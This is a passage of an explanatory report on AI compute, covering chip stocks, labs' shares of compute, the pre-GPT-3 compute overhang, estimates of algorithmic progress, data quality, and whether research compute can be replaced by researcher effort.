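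The stock of installed chips tripled in 2025, faster than sales grew, because the boom was so recent that a single year's sales exceeded those of all earlier years combined. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

Analysts convert all chips into H100-equivalents to compare a training run with the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in AI, by an H100's. By this measure, the world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. At 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, they could perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. A training run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would use 0.25% of that.

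If the largest run grows 5× a year and the stock of AI chips grows 2.5×, the run's share of the stock doubles every year. It reaches 1% after two years, 4% after four, 16% after six and 64% after eight. After nine years, the run would need 128% of all the AI chips in the world. A smaller initial share would only delay this, by one year for each halving.

Once the leading labs have no more share of AI compute to gain, their compute could in principle still grow 4× a year if the chip industry sped up. That would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts that spending at close to $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

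### What one lab can use

No lab can use the whole world's stock, so the limit for a single run comes sooner than in the example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The range reflects uncertainty about how many of the world's chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but only 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, and only 12 million if they take six.

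OpenAI also has to serve its users and run experiments. Suppose a lab has 12% of the world's compute and uses a fifth of its capacity for the year on one run. That run can use at most 2.4% of the world total. Under the growth rates above, the largest run would reach this share in a little over three years, not nine. The lab could exceed it by cutting back on other uses or by taking chips from other companies.

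So far, labs have been able to do the latter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for xAI. Together these are about 38% of the 16 million in operation. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models, or other systems such as the ones that choose posts and advertisements for Instagram.

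Five technology companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little and rented nearly all the compute they used. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but it rents out many of its chips and needs more for its other products, so it is unclear whether its own lab had more compute than OpenAI.

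A lab's access to compute can therefore change even when world supply doesn't. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which added about a quarter to the compute it had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share also grew. In those years, an individual lab was limited mostly by how much compute it could pay for and how quickly it could sign contracts. World supply may have started to matter more in 2026, when the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30%.

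### Whether an overhang existed before GPT-3

A compute overhang is existing compute that could support much larger training runs but that nobody yet uses that way. The term comes up often in debates about pausing AI development, but it also helps explain the timing of GPT-3. If there was an overhang before 2020, GPT-3 could have been trained earlier had someone spent the money, whereas without one it had to wait for the necessary chips.

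By 2018 the hardware to train GPT-3 existed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips and, according to Pilz and colleagues, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Its top speed was around 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second at the lower precision suited to AI training. At 40% utilisation, it could have performed GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP in under three days, while Roadrunner would have needed ten years in 2008. In three months, Summit could have performed about 35 times GPT-3's compute, or roughly half of GPT-4's. Real utilisation would probably have been lower, but even at a tenth of its top speed Summit would have needed less than two weeks for GPT-3.

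Summit belonged to the US government, which had built it for science, but companies had the hardware too, as DeepMind had shown with AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI noted in 2018 that most neural-network compute went to running finished models, so companies could switch many of those chips to training or afford to buy more. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on V100s, chips Nvidia had introduced in 2017. If price-performance improved 1.35× a year, the same run would have cost perhaps $10 million to $25 million in late 2017, about twice as much as in 2020. Google could easily have afforded that, though it was a lot to spend on a language experiment.

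Chips were thus cheap enough by about 2017, and the delay until 2020 came from the decision to spend. The growth of language models fits this account. Epoch AI found that the compute used for the largest ones grew very quickly until around mid-2020, then slowed to about 5× a year once they had caught up with the largest AI models of any kind. One would expect this pattern if developers first used up existing capacity and then had to wait for new machines. But the date of the slowdown is uncertain by more than a year either way, and growing interest in language models could have produced much the same curve.

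It is harder to say when the overhang began. On price alone it might go back to 2012, when a large company could already have afforded enough gaming cards to train GPT-3. But an overhang in the strict sense requires chips that can work together on one run, and researchers could not yet have used that many cards this way. From 2012 to 2014 most of the runs OpenAI studied used one to eight graphics chips, because few labs had the software and equipment to train on more. Over the next two years researchers used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Around 2016, much larger batches of training examples, faster connections between chips and other new methods finally made very large runs practical, at least for some tasks.

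Epoch AI has tentatively suggested a wider overhang across all of deep learning from 2010 to 2018. In its explanation, early experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so developers could scale them up quickly until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and required large dedicated clusters. However, the limits on combining chips suggest that developers could not have used some of that hardware for most of the period.

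A smaller gap has persisted since then. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Colossus 2, with its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days at 40% utilisation. But labs now also need such machines to serve paying customers and work through long queues of experiments, so a much larger training run would displace some of that work.

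## How much progress came from compute, from algorithms and from data

The compute used in training runs grew about a thousandfold in five years. Each FLOP also yielded better results by the end of that period, because researchers had found better network designs, training procedures and text. To compare these improvements with the growth in compute, researchers usually measure both in units of compute.

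### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a lab needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss with the old method and 2.5 × 10^20 with the new one, the gain is 4×. "Method" here covers almost everything except the compute, including the network's design, the training procedure, the split between parameters and tokens, and the choice of text.

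In estimates that divide AI progress between compute and efficiency, data is counted partly under each. Under the 6ND rule, training FLOP are about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a larger dataset counts as more compute. If the data is better but the number of tokens stays the same, FLOP don't change and the improvement counts as an efficiency gain.

People often quote a gain as a single number, as if a method that halves the cost of a small run would also halve the cost of a large one. Some simple algebra shows when that is true. Take the reducible loss, the part above the floor E in the scaling law. Suppose it is aC^(−α) when a lab spends C FLOP on the old method, and bC^(−β) when it spends C FLOP on the new one. (These exponents apply to total compute, unlike the ones for parameters and tokens in DeepMind's formula.) To match an old run of C FLOP, the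 new method needs C′ FLOP, where

bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the gain:

C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the new method's loss falls faster as compute grows, and the gain keeps rising.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured such curves for the LSTM, the leading language network before 2017, and for a modern Transformer. The fitted reducible loss is 39.7 · C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 · C^(−0.093) for the Transformer. An LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP has a reducible loss of 3.36, which the Transformer reaches with 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, a gain of 7×. With 10^18 FLOP the LSTM's loss falls to 2.47, which the Transformer reaches with 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP, a gain of 26×. The gain grows as C^0.28, where the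 exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093, so a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 3.6.

The measured gain also depends on which method's compute is held fixed. If the Transformer gets 10^18 FLOP, the LSTM needs about 90 times as much to catch up, because it improves more slowly as compute increases. A quoted gain therefore means little unless it comes with the amount of compute and the method that used it.

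### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of overall progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on three standard bodies of text. To DeepMind's scaling law they added the assumption that better methods make parameters and tokens more effective at a steady exponential rate. If a 2020 model predicted text better than a 2015 model, they attributed any improvement that its size and data could not explain to five years of better methods.

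On this basis, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to fourteen months. From 2014 to 2023, that amounts to a reduction of about 22,000×. Later authors usually give the period as 2012 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same years, so on a logarithmic scale it accounted for a little under 60% of the combined growth.

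Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. This gave 60–95% of the credit to scaling and 5–40% to better methods. For the step from an early Transformer of 2018 to GPT-3, larger models got 57%, more text 36% and better methods 7%.

The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues had no data showing a gain near that size, because nobody had trained a 2014 design with 2023 compute. They warned that some innovations might work only at large scale and that they could not distinguish the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Compute and methods had also improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate with any statistical model.

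*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that the formula treats all labs in a given year as equally skilled, when some have better methods than others. A lab can also decide how much data to use after seeing how well its methods work in small tests. If labs with better methods use less data, the formula will understate the effect of data and overstate the effect of the passage of time. Experiments that hold the method fixed put the exponent on data near 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high.

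Correcting a ninefold error in the growth rate across the whole estimate would reduce 22,000× to about 3×, which is hard to believe because direct tests of a few methods already find larger gains. Whitfill calls the correction a first pass and points out that the bias could run the other way if the labs with the most data also have the best methods. In his simulations, true progress was 45% a year, and the standard approach returned 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of a moderate correlation. Ho and colleagues offer another explanation for their low exponent, which is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where very different scaling laws look alike.

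A simpler approach is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls, but it is no more reliable. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed for image recognition halves every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its estimates also vary widely, and it has too few suitable models to test whether progress depends on scale.

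In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 estimate, called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thought progress was fast. His best guess, now including the stages after pretraining, was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

### Retraining the old designs

To find out which inventions accounted for the 22,000× gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more training compute the model then needed.

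Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the simple operation applied between layers, gave a 1.17× gain. A newer way to encode token positions gave 1.44×, and changes to normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, gave 1.87×. The AdamW optimiser, which updates the parameters, gave 1.67× over an older optimiser. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

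The combined gain from several changes was also smaller than the product of their individual gains. Four changes made since 2017 should together have given 3.55×, but undoing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33×. For the whole move from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate estimates multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. This is probably because engineers tune the parts of a network to work together, so removing one part hurts performance more than adding it originally helped. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overstate progress.

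Everything the team had tested added up to a gain of less than 10×, so they next studied the effect of scale. They trained three families of models on the same web text: LSTMs, modern Transformers and "retro" Transformers without the four later changes. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each family. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips.

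The two kinds of Transformer improved with compute at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, so the later changes hardly affected scaling. The LSTM improved much more slowly with compute, and the modern Transformer's lead over it grew from 7.9× at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29× at a loss of 2.5.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. In the table, "Kaplan" and "Chinchilla" are the two rules for dividing compute between parameters and tokens.

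| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer scaled by the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes whose value grows with scale therefore account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions yield a gain of only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would deliver in ten years. By this estimate, researchers with small budgets gained less from a decade of better algorithms than from better chips.

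The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better data, improved tokenizers or many small inventions could explain the difference, or the estimate could be too high.

### The value of the Chinchilla rule

The switch to Chinchilla scaling shows that a gain can grow with compute even when the network's design stays the same. The Kaplan rule puts most new compute into parameters. Its recommendation happens to be close to the best one around 10^19 FLOP, but moves further from it as compute increases. By the formula of Gundlach and colleagues, the gain from switching is about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 1.8× at 10^21 and 3.7× at the 2023 level.

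The 3.7× figure may be too high. The formula uses the constants that DeepMind originally published, and with the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues the figure falls to about 2.4×. Labs also did not follow the Kaplan rule exactly. The rule as Gundlach and colleagues state it would have given GPT-3 about three times as many parameters as OpenAI chose and a third as many tokens. With the corrected constants, a well-balanced run could have matched GPT-3 with about 60% of its compute, and Gopher with half of Gopher's.

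Ho and colleagues estimated the gain separately, at 1.75× for models of GPT-2's size and 4× for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. In practice the new rule probably cut the compute labs needed by about half, which saves a lot of money at this scale but is a small part of the 3,360×.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The total depends almost entirely on the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's. The team measured that gap on runs of up to roughly 10^18 FLOP and applied it to runs about ten thousand times larger. When they made the gap 25% smaller or larger while holding the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponent alone, which also shifts the curve within the measured range, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes kept the majority share in every case, so that conclusion is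 more robust than any particular total. An earlier version of the paper, with different fits and a longer extrapolation, gave 21,400×, the number that Forethought and others quote.

The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but hardly anyone has published on how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the team used passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers probably have their greatest advantage on long passages, so the comparison may understate the gap.

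Other estimates also show a large gain from the Transformer, but they differ on its size. The statistical model of Ho and colleagues gives 7.2×, with an interval of 3.3× to 46×. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates 20–50×, based on the translation results in the original Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer there beat a competing model that had used 23 times as much compute, and the larger one roughly matched a model that had used 52 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a gain of about 77× at 2017 levels of compute.

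Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests on two small versions of GPT-2. They had sorted methods beforehand into "compute-dependent" ones, which should do better as models grow, and "compute-independent" ones, which should help at any size.

| Method | Expected type | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
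| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Both kinds of modified attention hurt the small model and were nearly harmless in the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. A researcher who tried them only at the smaller size would have rejected them. But neither beat the baseline, and the supposedly independent methods lost much of their advantage when the model doubled in size. The tests used only two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps, so they are better evidence that small experiments can mislead than that the two categories are right.

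### Fast progress or none, with the same models

Suppose a lab trains a new Transformer every year with four times the compute and never changes the design. The lab will appear to make rapid algorithmic progress if its models are compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind each year, but none if each model is compared with the previous year's.

Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence and illustrate it with mixture-of-experts Transformers. These models contain many sub-networks, or experts, but use only a few for each token, so they can have far more parameters without a matching increase in FLOP. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The team assumes that a mixture-of-experts model is twice as compute-efficient as a dense Transformer at every scale. Under that assumption, as compute grows, the same series of models gains about 63% a year in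 efficiency when compared with the LSTM and 0% a year when compared with the dense Transformer.

The eight-month halving time therefore doesn't guarantee that matching today's best model will take half as much compute in eight months, though forecasters often assume it will. The halving time was measured from a decade-old baseline, and much of the measured progress may come from running one old invention at ever larger scale.

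The constant 2× was only a reading of earlier literature, and newer work suggests that the mixture's advantage over dense models also grows with compute. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage follows a power law. They predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a suitable design, then tested the prediction by training on a trillion tokens. A mixture that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters at a time slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion, with about a seventh of the compute.

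Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, likewise found that the efficiency gap widens with model size and training budget. According to Forethought, their fit implies a 20× gap at 10^20 FLOP, so the two groups agree on the direction but differ widely on the size. FLOP counts also understate the resources a mixture-of-experts model needs, because the machines still have to hold every expert in memory.

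Replacing 2× with 7× raises the 2023 total to about 11,800× and the scale-dependent share to 97%. This exaggerates what labs had in 2023, because the 7× comes from a 2025 design. But it suggests that leaving mixture-of-experts out of the scale-dependent group does not inflate the 88%.

### Better text

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one dataset, so they could not measure what better data contributed. An experiment published in September 2026 varied the data as well. The experimenters took one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text collections ranged from pages that Reddit users had upvoted to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered from a much larger web crawl. Losses on different text are not comparable, so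 the experimenters scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

Here too, the combined gain was well below the product of the separate gains. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave 12.0× and better recipes gave 3.7×, which would multiply to 44×. But the newest recipe on the newest text improved on the 2019 recipe on 2019 text by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years.

Model research still mattered. The experimenters think its main contribution was to make training at large scale practical. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and some steps become far too slow. Much of the work on normalisation, attention and mixtures of experts went into removing these obstacles. They don't arise in small runs, so small tests show little or no benefit from removing them. At the frontier, the old recipe might fail altogether. No amount of extra compute would then let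 it match the new one, so the gain, measured in compute, would have no finite value.

The gain from data could shrink with scale instead. A large model can absorb much more junk than a small one, which has little capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat the same pages many times. Forethought cites work in which filtering helps at low compute but does harm when compute is high enough. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with far more compute to find out whether data still beats recipes at the frontier.

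The 15× figure agrees fairly well with Karpathy's cheap reproduction of GPT-2, in which seven years of better methods and text together cut the compute by a factor of roughly ten or more. Both comparisons are at small scale, so growing compute cannot inflate them. They imply progress of around 1.5× a year, far slower than the 2.8× a year implied by the eight-month halving time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure, a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss. But training time also falls when programmers make the same calculation run faster, so it does not measure FLOP saved.

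Some improvements attributed to data come from compute used on other models. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, or train a small model to imitate a large one, which they call distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it imitated, with about 3% of the training compute. The usual accounts include only the small model's training, so the apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency omits the larger training run it depended on.

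### Compute or algorithms?

When a method's value depends on scale, there is no single way to divide progress between compute and algorithms. Suppose a lab moves from an LSTM with 10^16 FLOP to a Transformer with 10^22, and improvement is measured as the proportional fall in reducible loss. On the fitted curves, the switch to a Transformer accounts for 12% of the improvement if the lab switches before scaling up, and 37% if it switches afterwards. The lab ends up with the same model either way, and most of the 25-point difference comes from combining the new design with more compute. A Shapley value would divide that difference equally between compute and algorithms, but the equal split is a convention, not an empirical finding.

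If the extrapolation is even roughly right, the growth of compute was still necessary for most of the measured efficiency gains, because the inventions behind them improve efficiency little in small training runs. But more compute was not enough by itself. By the same extrapolation, an LSTM would have needed about 1,300 times the compute of a well-balanced 2023 Transformer to match it, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the estimate for GPT-4's training compute.

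Cunningham and colleagues compare two models of what would happen if compute stopped growing. The conventional model multiplies algorithmic quality by compute, so capabilities can improve indefinitely on fixed hardware as long as researchers have ideas. In an extreme alternative, a better algorithm helps only until its quality exceeds the compute available to exploit it, so capabilities stop improving soon after compute stops growing, however clever the researchers are. The evidence falls somewhere between the two, because better text and better training recipes did make small runs more efficient, but much more slowly than the headline estimates suggest.

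Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why past progress might be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve during a long freeze in compute. Labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for anything else. During a freeze, researchers might concentrate on getting more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do.

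None of these measurements covers reinforcement learning, a serious omission because many recent gains came from the later stages of training. Ho's newsletter article lists an estimate of roughly 10× for early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks, though these models also use much more inference compute. It also lists an informal figure from Anthropic of 3× a year for the later stages of training, but the company doesn't show how it derived this.

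Forethought suspects that RL depends strongly on scale. A model has to solve a task at least sometimes before RL can reward success, and small models trained with RL stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has published a curve showing how RL's gain changes with compute, like the one for the Transformer. Such a curve would be hard to produce because RL comes after several other stages of training that each affect the result.

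## Whether finding new ideas requires compute

The full value of many methods appears only in large training runs, but researchers may not need large runs to find them. Coming up with an idea takes almost no compute. To show that it works, researchers have to run a test in which it beats the existing method at some size. To prove that it works at scale, they need runs large enough that a lab would risk its next model on the result.

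The Transformer took far less compute to introduce than to prove at scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the training compute for every model in the original 2017 paper and got 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. Training GPT-3, which convinced much of the industry that the design was worth scaling, took nearly 8,000 times as much.

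### Sutskever's case for cheap discovery

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that a lack of compute used to hold ideas back but mostly no longer does, and that the field now has more companies than ideas. Researchers in the 1990s had good ideas, but their computers allowed only tiny demonstrations that convinced nobody. AlexNet later needed only two graphics chips. No experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which Sutskever equates to about two of today's.

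Patel replied that the Transformer didn't become famous at once, and that researchers adopted it because it kept working as compute increased. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Safe Superintelligence, with perhaps 50 ideas to choose from, could tell the next Transformer from an idea that would fail later. Sutskever answered that his company has more research compute than its $3 billion in funding suggests, because its rivals spend much of their money on inference and product features and divide the rest among many projects. Patel pointed to estimates that OpenAI alone spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments.

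They disagree less than it seems, because Sutskever accepts that building the best system takes a lot of compute, especially when every lab uses the same approach. He claims only that a truly different idea can be shown to work at a modest scale. AlexNet and the Transformer were, but he chose those examples knowing that they had succeeded. Other ideas may have looked just as good in small tests and then failed, and nobody has counted them.

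### What 36 published innovations cost

Barnett compiled a more systematic list of 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. He estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Nine took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these were ways to spread a training run over many chips. They don't change the model's arithmetic, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Checking them still requires many chips, though, and one such scheme from 2021 used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

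| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention (computes attention faster) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

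Among the other 27 innovations, compute per innovation grew about 2.5× a year (95% interval: 1.9× to 3.4×). Price-performance improved only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were spending more on each innovation. Compute for the largest training runs grew faster still, at 4× to 5× a year.

Barnett then found that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap at GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

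That conclusion depends heavily on the older entries. All eight innovations from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2, and seven took at least thirty times as much. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed most of the earlier innovations but none from 2024, at least in the form researchers tested.

Researchers might have managed with much less compute than they used. People with large clusters tend to use them, and under a cap they would have run smaller tests and dropped bad ideas sooner. On the other hand, Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret. The totals are therefore a lower limit on the compute researchers used, but they don't show how much the ideas required.

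### Whether small tests hide the best ideas

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) is more pessimistic about research with little compute. He was one of the University of Chicago researchers who worked with Sanderson and colleagues to divide methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. He suggests that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the gain from better algorithms. If these methods look useless in small tests, only labs with a lot of compute will recognise their value.

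His example is multi-query attention, which saves memory by letting parts of the attention calculation share data. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it on small models, where memory was not a problem, and it became important only as models grew. But the benefit was already visible in a small test. Sanderson and colleagues report that in the 2019 paper, multi-query attention cut part of the time needed to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

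The Transformer is also weak evidence that finding new ideas requires large amounts of compute, because it beat its rivals in a training run of only 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers often first identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments. Such experiments can mislead, as they did with sparse attention, but researchers can still find some important ideas through them.

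The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though there are few frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s perform 10^23 FLOP in about a month, roughly what a typical 2024 innovation on Barnett's list took. That is far beyond most university groups but a tiny part of a frontier lab's capacity.

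### What labs spend on experiments

Company budgets show how much labs value experiments. Epoch AI used press reports on OpenAI's finances to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on inference. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

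Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. Two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026, and similar calculations gave 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

Some of the rest paid for generating training data, rehearsing final runs and training models that the companies never released, rather than for finding ideas. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents that relied partly on projections. They are also in dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the experiments' share of FLOP is probably lower than their share of spending.

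OpenAI was losing billions of dollars, so it had good reason to cut its spending on R&D compute if cheap tests gave it enough information. But Epoch AI reports that this spending was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from publications, rumours and the outputs of better models. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. The data from these three companies therefore provides little evidence of how much experimentation followers avoid.

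### Replacing compute with research effort

Suppose a lab can't get more chips but can hire more researchers or run more AI agents. Its progress then depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research:

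F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research input, K is experiment compute, L is research effort and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and research effort can replace each other. If compute stays fixed, extra effort can keep raising F when σ is above 1, but only up to a limit set by compute when σ is below 1.

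For example, let K, L and F all start at 1 and let γ be 0.5. The lab then multiplies its research effort by ten without adding compute. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and F becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and F becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8.

| Research effort | F if σ = 0.5 | F if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 1 |
| 10× | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100× | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000× | 2.00 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, extra effort can at most double the research input, and the additional researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. If σ is 2, they could make up for the shortage by designing better experiments and choosing them more carefully.

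σ is central to whether a software-only intelligence explosion could happen. In that scenario, AI systems improve the algorithms, which makes the next AI researchers better or cheaper to run, and progress keeps speeding up without new chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, this can happen only if each advance makes further advances so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually cause an explosion, a condition they find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

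### Two conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A cost-conscious lab should use more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute and the lab responds by using over 1% more compute per employee, σ is above 1. Their estimate from 27 yearly observations was 2.58, which means researchers and compute are good substitutes.

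They then measured research compute by how many frontier-size experiments it could run, instead of in FLOP. The price of a FLOP fell, but frontier models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they couldn't do without these experiments. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10, which is below the minimum of zero the theory allows but statistically indistinguishable from it. If σ were zero, ten times as many researchers would add nothing.

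The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant, which leaves little evidence about how labs respond when that number changes. The estimate of 2.58 also fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, a value that would make the inputs weak complements.

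Better data might not produce a single value of σ either, because σ may differ between kinds of research. A researcher looking for a faster way to do the same arithmetic can run small tests and benefits directly when chips get cheaper. A researcher testing a method whose effect depends on scale needs larger experiments as frontier models grow.

Newer theoretical work doesn't resolve whether finding new ideas requires compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements and leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute for later study.

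### If compute stopped growing

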